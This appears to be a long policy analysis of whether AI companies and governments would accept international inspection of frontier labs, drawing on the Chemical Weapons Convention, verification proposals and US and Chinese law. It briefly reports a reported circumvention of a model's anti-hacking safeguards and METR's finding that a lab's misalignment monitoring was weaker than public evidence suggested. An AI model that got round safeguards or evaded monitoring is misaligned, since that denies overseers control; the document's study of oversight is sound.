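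In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework, in a letter first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else has to guess at the rules. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system.

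Leaked details suggest that the leading firms carry most of the burden. The framework exempts American companies' open-weight models, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Wall Street Journal, 2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, mainly those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX might not be covered. The government may hold a model for up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI had already delayed its newest models while officials finished the rules. Some of the people Nolan describes think the exemption helps companies that are trying to catch up. Others think it could hurt open-weight developers, who don't know whether they could submit a model for approval if they wanted to.

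The smaller labs have a reasonable complaint about access, since a company that knows the rules can plan its releases around them. But the administration decided whom to invite and what to keep secret, and there is no public evidence that the large labs asked it to shut others out. The episode shows that a review system can favour leading companies, but not that those companies supported it for that reason.

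### Accusations of regulatory capture

Critics have accused AI companies of regulatory capture, or steering regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was using fear to do this and was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted smaller companies. OpenAI's founders had also proposed exempting smaller developers when they called for an international agency in 2023.

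In his September 2026 essay, Amodei mentioned the accusation again and said Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". He also called on governments to make other frontier companies admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic was doing, and wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His critics can cite these statements, since a company might make them to protect its lead. But a company might also make them because it sincerely wanted to slow down and feared that a less careful rival would overtake it.

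### Why the leaders might not gain

Most proposals for AI inspection would exempt small companies, which removes the large lab's advantage in the worked example. The large lab would pay its $20 million, the small labs would pay nothing, and the price would not change. The leaders might even lose customers to small firms outside the regime. A threshold as high as the one Baker and colleagues propose would cover only the leading labs, and a fixed cost gives no company much advantage over rivals of similar size.

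A treaty with a very low threshold, like the plan by Scher and colleagues, would be more useful to a large company, because small neoclouds would struggle to host permanent inspectors and a hyperscaler might gain their customers. But the same plan would ban the large training runs that frontier labs pay hyperscalers to host, so a hyperscaler would probably lose more than it gained.

Leading labs also have the most valuable secrets, so an inspector could steal more from them than from their smaller rivals. If inspection in the worked example carried a 1 per cent chance each year of a leak that cost the large lab $8 billion, the expected loss would be $80 million a year, which would cancel the entire gain. A lab with a strong lead might reasonably value its secrets at more than $8 billion.

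The treaty could still be a good one even if a leading firm supported inspection for selfish reasons. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for alliances between "the green and the greedy", because a rule has supporters inside the industry when some companies expect to profit from it. By Dugoua's calculation, CFC production fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade of the Montreal Protocol, whatever DuPont's reasons for supporting it. Salop and Scheffman warn that a strategy that only raises costs and prices makes society poorer, but they count only profits and the benefit to customers, so their analysis would leave out the benefit of a treaty that prevented a catastrophe.

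A company's motives still affect which inspection rules it supports. If it wants to burden its competitors, it will push for paperwork and fees that small firms cannot afford, whether or not these make anyone safer.

### What a company would do in each case

DuPont's behaviour suggests that firms support regulation more as they become able to profit from it, and less when it threatens their own products. In 1987 DuPont and other American producers protested loudly against the 50 per cent cut in CFCs, according to Parson, although a company sure of its substitutes should have welcomed deep cuts. By 1991 DuPont was commercialising substitutes, and its executives were urging the American government to phase out CFCs faster. Meanwhile it opposed strict limits on some of the substitutes it planned to sell.

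An AI company's reaction to an exemption for small firms would also help show whether it wants inspection for safety or to burden its rivals. A company concerned with safety would probably accept an exemption for developers whose models pose little danger, and be willing to pay a larger share of the costs. One that wants to burden rivals would probably fight the exemption or lose interest in the treaty. It might also favour checks on its competitors' practices, such as releasing open weights, while resisting checks on how it uses its own unreleased models.

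A company can also show its motives by acting before its rivals have to. Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators without waiting for other labs, which burdened Anthropic and did not by itself raise any competitor's costs. That is evidence against the view that it accepted inspection to burden its rivals, though a company that wanted a better reputation might have done the same. If Congress never requires other labs to follow, Anthropic's decision to keep or remove the evaluators will be more informative, because a company that had mainly hoped to burden its rivals would have little reason to keep them.

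## The case that firms would refuse inspection to protect their secrets

A lab that backed inspection to burden its rivals would also have to let inspectors near its own secrets, which may be worth more than any advantage it gained. Drug makers opposed routine visits under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason. AI companies may have even more to lose, because much of what they own is information that a rival could use immediately.

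### What inspectors might learn

The damage from a leak depends on how easily someone can carry the secret away and how long it stays valuable. The table gives rough judgements of both.

| Secret | Where inspectors might find it | How easily someone could take it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Lab, or the data center that runs the model | Easy to copy with access to the machines, impossible to memorise | Months, until rivals have a better model |
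| Training methods and research results | Lab | Very easy, since the main idea may fit in a sentence | Months to a few years, until rivals discover them |
| Training data | Lab | Bulky, but the list of sources and filtering rules is short | Years, because developers can reuse good data |
| Research plans and unreleased test results | Lab | Easy to remember | Weeks or months |
| Cluster design (how chips, cables, cooling and software fit together) | Data center | Partly visible on a tour; the rest is in software and manuals | About two years, until newer chips need a new design |
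| Customers' workloads | Data center | Usage logs are easy to copy; encryption may hide the content | Varies; medical records can stay sensitive for a lifetime |
| Chip designs and manufacturing know-how | Chip company | Design files are easy to copy; factory skills are hard to pick up on a visit | Years |
| Sales records | Chip company | Easy to copy | About a year |

Model weights are the most obvious target for theft. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. But nobody can memorise a terabyte, and a lab can keep visitors away from any machine that could copy the weights.

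Training methods are harder to protect from a visitor. An inspector might learn in conversation that a certain mix of data works well, or that a promising approach failed after months of effort. British officials can check that OPCW inspectors have erased their hard drives, but that check doesn't cover what the inspectors remember.

Even routine data can reveal secrets. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cited a study for the Chemical Manufacturers Association which suggested that a trained engineer could work out a company's technology by combining individually harmless data. Several months of power readings from a data center might show when a lab began a large training run and roughly how big it was.

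### Why a stolen AI secret is easier to use

An American trial inspection at Monsanto's chemical plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested how much a spy could learn. The inspection team included a company engineer who did not know the site and whose job was to collect trade secrets. In two and a half days of looking around and reading plant records, he learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. The US Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because he had no inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team.

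A competitor with the engineer's notes would still have needed to build or convert a plant, obtain the raw materials and make the process run reliably. An AI lab that stole a training method could begin testing it within days, because it would already have the equivalent of the plant: chips that can run almost any method. A thief with stolen weights would need even less, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Only the chip manufacturers are much like chemical companies in this respect, because their know-how is of little use without a very expensive factory.

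A company whose secrets were stolen during an inspection would struggle to prove it. In the chemical industry, the first sign of theft is often a foreign competitor selling a similar product at a lower price. In AI there might be no sign, since researchers at different labs often have the same idea and people change jobs frequently. The CWC also gives the OPCW immunity from lawsuits. A company could sue an inspector who had lost immunity, but an individual could hardly repay billions of dollars.

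Choosing inspectors is also difficult. OTA quoted an analyst who pointed out that the people whose industrial experience best qualified them to inspect a chemical plant were also the most capable of stealing from it. An AI inspector would need to understand training logs well enough to notice something odd, and many people with that skill work for a frontier lab or would like to work for one.

A lab could also refuse for safety reasons. If inspectors leaked a more efficient way to train models, every developer that learned of it could move faster, including careless ones. Such a leak would be a serious failure for a treaty meant to slow AI development. This argument could still be right even though it is convenient for a company that wants to protect its profits.

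### How much inspectors would add to ordinary espionage

OTA thought CWC inspections might add little to industrial espionage, partly because they would be an awkward way to spy. A foreign company that wanted a particular secret would almost certainly find it easier to bribe an employee than to get an agent into the inspectorate, onto the team for the right plant, and past the escorts.

In a 1992 survey that OTA cited, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied had already suffered attempts to take business secrets, 21 in all. Six of these attempts cost the victims a total of $86.25 million, or about $14 million each. Current or former employees took part in 37 per cent of the incidents. The sample was tiny, and companies that had lost secrets were probably more likely to reply.

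OTA's reasoning applies fairly well to AI training methods, which departing employees already take from lab to lab. It applies less well to weights, because a lab may let very few people copy them, and giving outsiders access could add a good deal to the risk. OTA also assumed short and infrequent visits, so a lab facing whole-lab inspection can take little reassurance from its judgement.

The OPCW has had trouble keeping information confidential since it began work in 1997. In 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian agents trying to get into its Wi-Fi network from a car parked near its headquarters. The next year, someone leaked an internal document from its investigation of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An OPCW inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former officials had breached their duty of confidentiality. These cases concerned international politics rather than a company's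 trade secrets, and commercial theft is so hard to detect that the absence of known cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred. But they suggest that an AI inspectorate would attract hackers, especially if it kept several labs' secrets in one place.

### How well the CWC's protections would work for AI

The CWC's negotiators included a Confidentiality Annex at the chemical industry's suggestion. It requires the OPCW to ask for only the information it needs. The OPCW must classify and securely store whatever a company marks as confidential, show it only to staff who need it, and where possible handle it in a form that does not identify the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. A commission hears disputes over breaches.

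An AI treaty could copy most of these rules, and a five-year duty of confidentiality would outlast many of the secrets in the table. Some analysts wanted to go further and bar chemical inspectors from working in industry for five years after they left the OPCW. A similar ban in AI would make it very hard to recruit good inspectors, because researchers who took the job would give up some of the best-paid years of their careers.

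Each CWC member can also reject inspectors it doesn't trust. American labs would probably want their government to reject inspectors with ties to Chinese AI companies, and Chinese labs would want the reverse. If both governments used this right freely, the teams would consist mostly of people from third countries. That might reassure the companies, but each government might doubt that the inspectors knew enough about frontier models to find anything.

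Facility agreements set out in advance which parts of a plant inspectors may visit, which records they may read and where they may take samples. Such an agreement would suit a data center, where the machines stay in place and inspectors would mainly want to see racks, meters and usage logs. A lab changes its projects and software constantly, so an agreement listing particular systems would soon be out of date. OpenAI's scoped rules for Apollo Research resemble a facility agreement but last only four months.

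Managed access can be simple. OTA thought a piece of tape over a gauge would sometimes be enough, and suggested that companies turn off computers and move sensitive documents. At one trial inspection, the host kept drawings in a locked container on site so that inspectors could consult them on later visits without taking them away. A data center operator could likewise cover labels and screens, and a lab could let inspectors read documents in a room with no phones or network connection.

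How much a lab could hide would depend on the rule inspectors were enforcing. A chemical inspector can tell that a plant isn't making nerve agent without learning the details of its secret process. Likewise, an AI inspector checking a limit on computing power needs to know how much a training run used, but not which methods went into it. But if a treaty banned certain kinds of research, as Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to understand the research itself, and managed access would let a lab hide very little.

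Sampling is the most useful model for AI. A company can ask inspectors to analyse chemical samples on site and test only for chemicals the treaty covers. OTA described a "blinded" instrument for this. An ordinary instrument displays a pattern for each compound in the sample, which could reveal the company's product. The blinded version would compare the patterns internally with a library of banned chemicals and report only whether any matched.

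### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Several proposals for AI verification would work like the blinded instrument. Baker and colleagues want checks that identify which models, data and code a developer used without giving anyone the chance to steal them. Their main tool is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have examined and physically secured. The cluster would take in the company's secrets and release only the result of the check.

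One method, re-running samples of a lab's declared work, would go roughly like this:

1. During training, the lab regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, along with the code and data it is using.
2. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if the lab changed the file later.
3. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the training run at random.
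4. The lab loads the files for those stretches into the trusted cluster, which checks the fingerprints and repeats the work.
5. The cluster reports whether it ended up with the same model as the lab did.

Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of a training run. Suppose a lab divides a run into 10,000 equal stretches and has misdescribed 1 per cent of them. If inspectors re-ran 300 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one misdescribed stretch, using 3 per cent of the original computing. For a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, 3 per cent is about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could finish in three or four days. The largest runs are now much bigger and would take correspondingly longer.

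Labs are familiar with the basic operation, since they already save unfinished models in case a machine fails. But AI chips do not always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, so engineers would have to control these differences or agree on how much to tolerate. Nobody has yet built a cluster that rival states trust.

Network taps would check a lab's work as it ran by copying the traffic between chips to a trusted cluster, which would test whether the traffic matched the work the lab had declared. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers could fit some taps to existing data centers, but the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips. They list both the taps and the method of analyzing the traffic as unsolved problems.

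A tap would worry a company's security staff more than a human inspector would, because it would sit on the cables that carry the model itself, and a faulty or compromised one could leak all of it. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices thoroughly. The company would then have to trust equipment that a rival government had helped to approve, instead of trusting the inspectors.

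Cryptographic proofs need no tap or trusted cluster. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which model produced an answer. The company commits to a model by fixing a digital fingerprint of it, then produces a mathematical proof with each answer that the answer came from that model. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents this mainly as a way for customers to check that nobody has secretly substituted another model, but adds that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

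FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for provable inference, works but is much too slow for routine use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so an answer that normally costs one cent to compute might cost close to a dollar. The proof also shows only which model gave an answer, not how the lab trained that model, how much computing the lab used or whether the model is safe. Inspectors under a treaty might use it to confirm that a company was running the version they had approved, perhaps by checking a small sample of answers.

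These tools weaken the case for refusal only where a treaty's rules cover something a computer can check, such as the size of a training run. People would have to read internal documents and talk to employees to judge whether a lab's staff take warning signs seriously.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic has already let outsiders read documents it keeps from the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written on behalf of METR, assessed the company's internal risk report from August 2026. The reviewers worked only from the report, before Anthropic gave its evaluators wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. Its comments led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

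Those conclusions were critical of Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell the public this without publishing the examples, much as an OPCW team can report a discrepancy without publishing a plant's records.

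METR's next project investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It was more in-depth and involved far more secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of its evidence, which included data on training runs, the computing used for each kind of work, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. An inspector verifying a slowdown would ask for much the same things.

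Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said this information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the cuts, and say which findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know that METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but cannot check most of the reasons.

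Companies may also withhold information that is merely awkward. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether its models have reached a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they already had. The more candid wording seems unlikely to have helped a competitor much.

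British MPs then asked to see what Anthropic had removed from METR's assessment, in a letter of 27 November from Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to provide the full report or the missing information because it was too commercially sensitive. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off".

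Anthropic has been more open to outside evaluators than most of its rivals, and Britain is a friendly country whose AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's models. If the company will not show these pages to British MPs, it seems very unlikely to show them to a team that includes officials from China. However, the parliamentary committee asked for a copy of the document, whereas a treaty could let inspectors read one at Anthropic's offices, under secrecy agreements and without taking anything away.

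Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding the material from the public, but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, a public body's promise of secrecy will have been enough to change its mind. If it refuses again, an international inspectorate would probably have to offer much stronger protection than a promise.

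## The case that governments would decide, in the United States and in China

Anthropic could turn down the British MPs because they were only making a request, but a government with the right law can require inspection. States negotiate treaties, legislatures turn them into national law, and companies comply because refusal is a crime. On this view, it hardly matters whether AI companies want inspection, just as OPCW inspectors can enter a British chemical plant whatever its owners think of the CWC.

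The governments of the United States and China can both require companies to accept inspection, and can also forbid it when a company is willing. It is less clear that they decide independently of the companies, at least in Washington.

### What an American company can refuse

The US Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm that had turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. For routine inspections, the government can get an "administrative" warrant without evidence of wrongdoing, as long as it shows that it picked the site under a neutral plan.

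The US Supreme Court lets inspectors enter businesses without a warrant in a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as liquor, guns and mining. Frontier AI has no such history, so judges would probably insist on warrants. A treaty could not remove a warrant requirement, because American courts put constitutional rights above treaties.

Under Congress's 1998 law implementing the CWC, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, a company can delay a routine inspection but not prevent it. Officials must first ask the owner for permission, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". Officials can then ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the company present. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue the warrant if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the site has to report under the treaty, that the OPCW chose it by the agreed method,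 and that the visit stays within the yearly limits. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law.

A challenge inspection is harder to force. The government needs a criminal search warrant, so it must show a judge probable cause that someone has broken the law. Suppose China intercepted a phone call and, based on it, accused an American lab of running a secret training project. China might not want to reveal the intercept to an American court, and without evidence the judge would have to refuse the warrant.

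The law also keeps inspectors away from research, personnel, pricing and financial data unless the treaty requires access. This restriction would hardly affect a count of AI chips, but research records are much of what inspectors would read in a whole-lab inspection. An AI treaty would therefore have to explicitly require access to them, which would give companies a specific clause to lobby against.

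Another part of the act gives chemical companies a protection that AI labs would badly want: a company can sue the American government for damage that an OPCW inspector wrongfully causes. Unlike an individual inspector, the government could afford to repay a large loss. But Congress might be reluctant to offer the same protection for AI secrets worth billions of dollars.

### Exceptions for national security

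The 1998 law lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. The CWC gives its members no such right, and any other country could copy the American exception. The law also bars sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, although the OPCW relies on laboratories in several countries to confirm disputed results.

In AI, the closest equivalent to a chemical sample would be a saved copy of a model or a set of training logs. Inspectors could accept a rule that kept these in the country, as long as they could re-run the work on a trusted cluster there. China would presumably want a cluster on its own soil too. A presidential veto of inspections would do more harm than such a rule, because a president would be most likely to use it to protect the labs that work most closely with the military, and these may be the labs that most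 worry a foreign government.

American officials have refused inspectors access to buildings without using the veto. Steve Goldman, whose office at the Commerce Department oversaw the chemical industry's compliance, said in a 2002 speech that OPCW teams had asked in 2000 and 2001 to enter buildings outside the declared plants at some American sites. Officials refused because the inspectors would not name an ambiguity they needed to clear up, as the treaty requires for such access. The inspectors recorded "uncertainties". Goldman said these reflected a disagreement over the rules rather than a suspicion of cheating, and that all were resolved after inspectors began to explain their requests.

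Goldman was defending his own department's decisions, so the inspectors might have described events differently. But in his account, it was the government that read the treaty narrowly and refused access. If government escorts do this, companies may have little need to resist inspectors themselves.

### The chemical industry and the Senate

Before any of this could apply, two-thirds of the senators voting had to approve the CWC. President Clinton sent them the treaty in November 1993, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association supported it. In September 1996 the administration called off a vote because it expected to lose. The Senate approved the treaty the following April.

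The association had supported the treaty throughout, so its support cannot explain why the Senate was ready to approve it in 1997 but not in 1996. In between, the administration negotiated with Republican senators over 28 conditions, including the ban on sending samples abroad and the warrant rules. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader whose doubts had helped to block the first attempt, also came to support the treaty. Senators removed a further condition that would have required the president to reject inspectors from certain hostile countries.

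Even so, opposition from the industry would probably have defeated the treaty. It passed with 74 votes and needed 67, so it would have failed if eight supporters had voted no. Critics were already calling it a burden on business, and senators would have found that far more convincing if the largest chemical companies had agreed.

Goldman went further and credited the world's chemical companies with making the treaty possible. That may be true of the long negotiations, but the treaty did not need American ratification to enter into force. It had enough ratifications by the end of October 1996, almost six months before the Senate voted.

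An AI treaty would face the same two-thirds rule. A president could instead sign an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's approval, but would probably still need a law from Congress to make private labs admit foreign inspectors. Companies could try to influence the rules at each stage. The government does decide in the United States, but an industry can block a treaty by persuading only part of it.

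### When the government stops a willing company

The US government can quickly cut off foreign access to an AI model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

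The government apparently feared that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said publicly that it thought the problem was minor, but complied with the order the same day. Two weeks later Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

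The Commerce Department may have exceeded its powers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export, because the department had long held that using cloud software from abroad did not count as an export. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, although one of the rules the department relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

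These doubts would help a chatbot's users more than they would help a foreign inspector. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if it happens in California. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues against the order on the ground that a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The essay accepts that access to the weights themselves probably would count as a release, and an inspector might need that kind of access.

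A lab hosting an international team could therefore need licences from the Commerce Department for the team's foreign members. Inspectors who only looked briefly at a screen might not need one, because the department has said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. But inspectors could not do a serious inspection if they had to keep every look brief, so a treaty's implementing law would have to exempt them from the licence requirement.

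### Secret tests and secret results

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up the voluntary system for reviewing models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Officials measure the models' hacking abilities in a classified process. The White House also promises to protect companies' intellectual property and rules out using the system as a compulsory licence. The June order showed that the government had other ways to stop a release.

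The NSA's deputy director has since said that the agency wants access to all AI models (DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued for details of the review system (Hale (2026), *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus thought revealed very little (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). If Americans have to sue to learn how the government tests models, officials will not readily explain it to international inspectors.

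Governments also have security reasons for secrecy. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that American intelligence agencies tested Mythos on some of their most secure systems and that it found weaknesses within hours. Anthropic had also reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to help with cyberattacks (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). A foreign inspector who could search such a company's messages might find a list of weaknesses in US government systems.

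A company could keep this work on a separate site and let inspectors see the rest. Negotiators would then have to agree how to check that nobody was moving forbidden training to the closed site. Military sites caused a similar problem in the CWC talks, but the boundary would be harder to draw at a lab that serves the same model to commercial customers and the NSA.

### Who controls China's AI companies

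Chinese AI companies differ in who owns them, but all of them depend on the government's permission to operate.

| Kind of company | Examples | Government's role |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned | China Telecom, China Mobile | Owns a controlling share and appoints the top managers |
| State-backed | Zhipu, iFlytek | State funds or companies hold shares alongside private investors |
| Private | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | Regulates the company, and sometimes holds a small stake with special rights |

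In China, the categories of state and private company overlap. A state fund owns 1 per cent of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries and has a seat on that subsidiary's board. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, but it still needs the regulators' goodwill.

Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Seoul commitments on AI safety in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect their data and be more open about safety. These promises resemble those of American labs and do not include admitting foreign inspectors.

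Chinese companies have less choice about domestic inspectors. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, anyone who offers generative AI to the Chinese public must cooperate with official inspections. If asked, a company must explain the source, amount and labelling of its training data and how its algorithms work. This is more than OPCW inspectors would normally learn about a chemical company's research. Officials have mainly used these powers to control what chatbots tell the public, but collecting the same information for a treaty would be a fairly small step.

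A Chinese lab would therefore probably admit inspectors only if Beijing told it to. The companies could still have some influence over that decision. Officials want them to catch up with American labs, and a company could privately warn officials that inspection would slow it down. Such lobbying leaves far fewer public traces than a campaign in the Senate, so outsiders could easily underestimate it.

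### Inspectors and data in China

China joined the CWC at the start and has one of the world's largest chemical industries. OPCW inspectors have made several hundred visits there, both to commercial plants and to places where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. Many of China's large chemical companies are state-owned, so state ownership does not by itself keep international inspectors out.

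The CWC places a fairly light inspection burden on large countries, however. Its formula would give a country with 1,000 Schedule 3 and other production sites 53 visits a year, but the treaty limits the combined total to 20, so an average site could expect one visit in 50 years. China's acceptance of these terms is weak evidence that it would let inspectors work permanently in DeepSeek's offices.

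Since then, China has also passed laws restricting what companies may show to foreigners. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. Companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and the state secrets law gives officials wide discretion over what counts as a secret. A Chinese lab that handed its training logs to foreign inspectors on its own initiative could be in serious legal trouble.

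These laws give Beijing control but do not prevent it from agreeing to a treaty. The Data Security Law requires officials to handle foreign requests according to China's treaties or the principle of "equality and reciprocity". If China signed an agreement on AI inspection, its officials could approve the necessary transfers. The US equivalent would be an exemption from export controls, which Congress would have to create.

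### What Beijing and Washington have agreed so far

China's government has often called for international cooperation on AI, preferably through the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports testing AI systems according to their risks, but does not propose letting foreigners inspect AI labs. China has, however, long asked for a binding system to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Supporting such a system is easier while the United States opposes it, because Chinese laboratories will not face inspection soon.

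After Trump visited China in May 2026, the Foreign Ministry in Beijing announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, and that they expected Washington to tighten its restrictions anyway.

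Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced agreements to create a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xi stressed that humans must keep control of AI. Before the visit, Trump said he would like to leave AI "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?*, 2026). Both leaders rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026).

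The November talks went a little further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would share methods for testing AI and set up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

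Neither government has announced inspections to check these promises, and outsiders would find it very hard to verify whether a human took part in a military decision. Shared testing methods could be useful later, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on how to measure a model. But Trump said at the same Shenzhen gathering that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). At the end of 2026, the US government does not want a treaty, and the Chinese government has not offered inspections.

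### The dispute over Chinese companies' auditors

China has already given way once to American demands to inspect private firms. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up after Enron, inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, including foreign companies. For more than a decade, China would not let the board examine the working papers of auditors in China. Chinese officials argued that the papers might contain state secrets and that foreign regulators had no authority there.

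The United States gained leverage in 2020, after the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, then listed on Nasdaq, admitted to inventing about $300 million of sales. Congress voted to ban trading in any company whose auditor the board could not inspect for three years running, and later cut the period to two years. More than 250 Chinese companies stood to lose their American listings.

In August 2022 Chinese and American regulators signed an agreement that each side described differently. The PCAOB said it could choose any audit, read the complete papers with nothing blacked out, and question the auditors. China's securities regulator emphasised that Chinese officials would hand over the papers and take part in the interviews. It also pointed out that the terms bound both sides equally and let China inspect auditors in the United States.

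More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They found serious deficiencies in seven, so the inspections were a real check. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for the first time. The agreement was still working at the end of 2025, and no Chinese company had lost its listing under the 2020 law. The threat of delisting remains, because the board can reverse its finding on access whenever China obstructs it.

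Some state-owned companies left the New York Stock Exchange before anyone could inspect their auditors. PetroChina, Sinopec, China Life and two others announced their departure two weeks before the agreement, and two state-owned airlines followed in January 2023. They cited the cost of an American listing and how few of their shares traded there. These reasons are believable, since the companies raised most of their money elsewhere, but the timing suggests that Beijing also preferred to keep their auditors' papers private.

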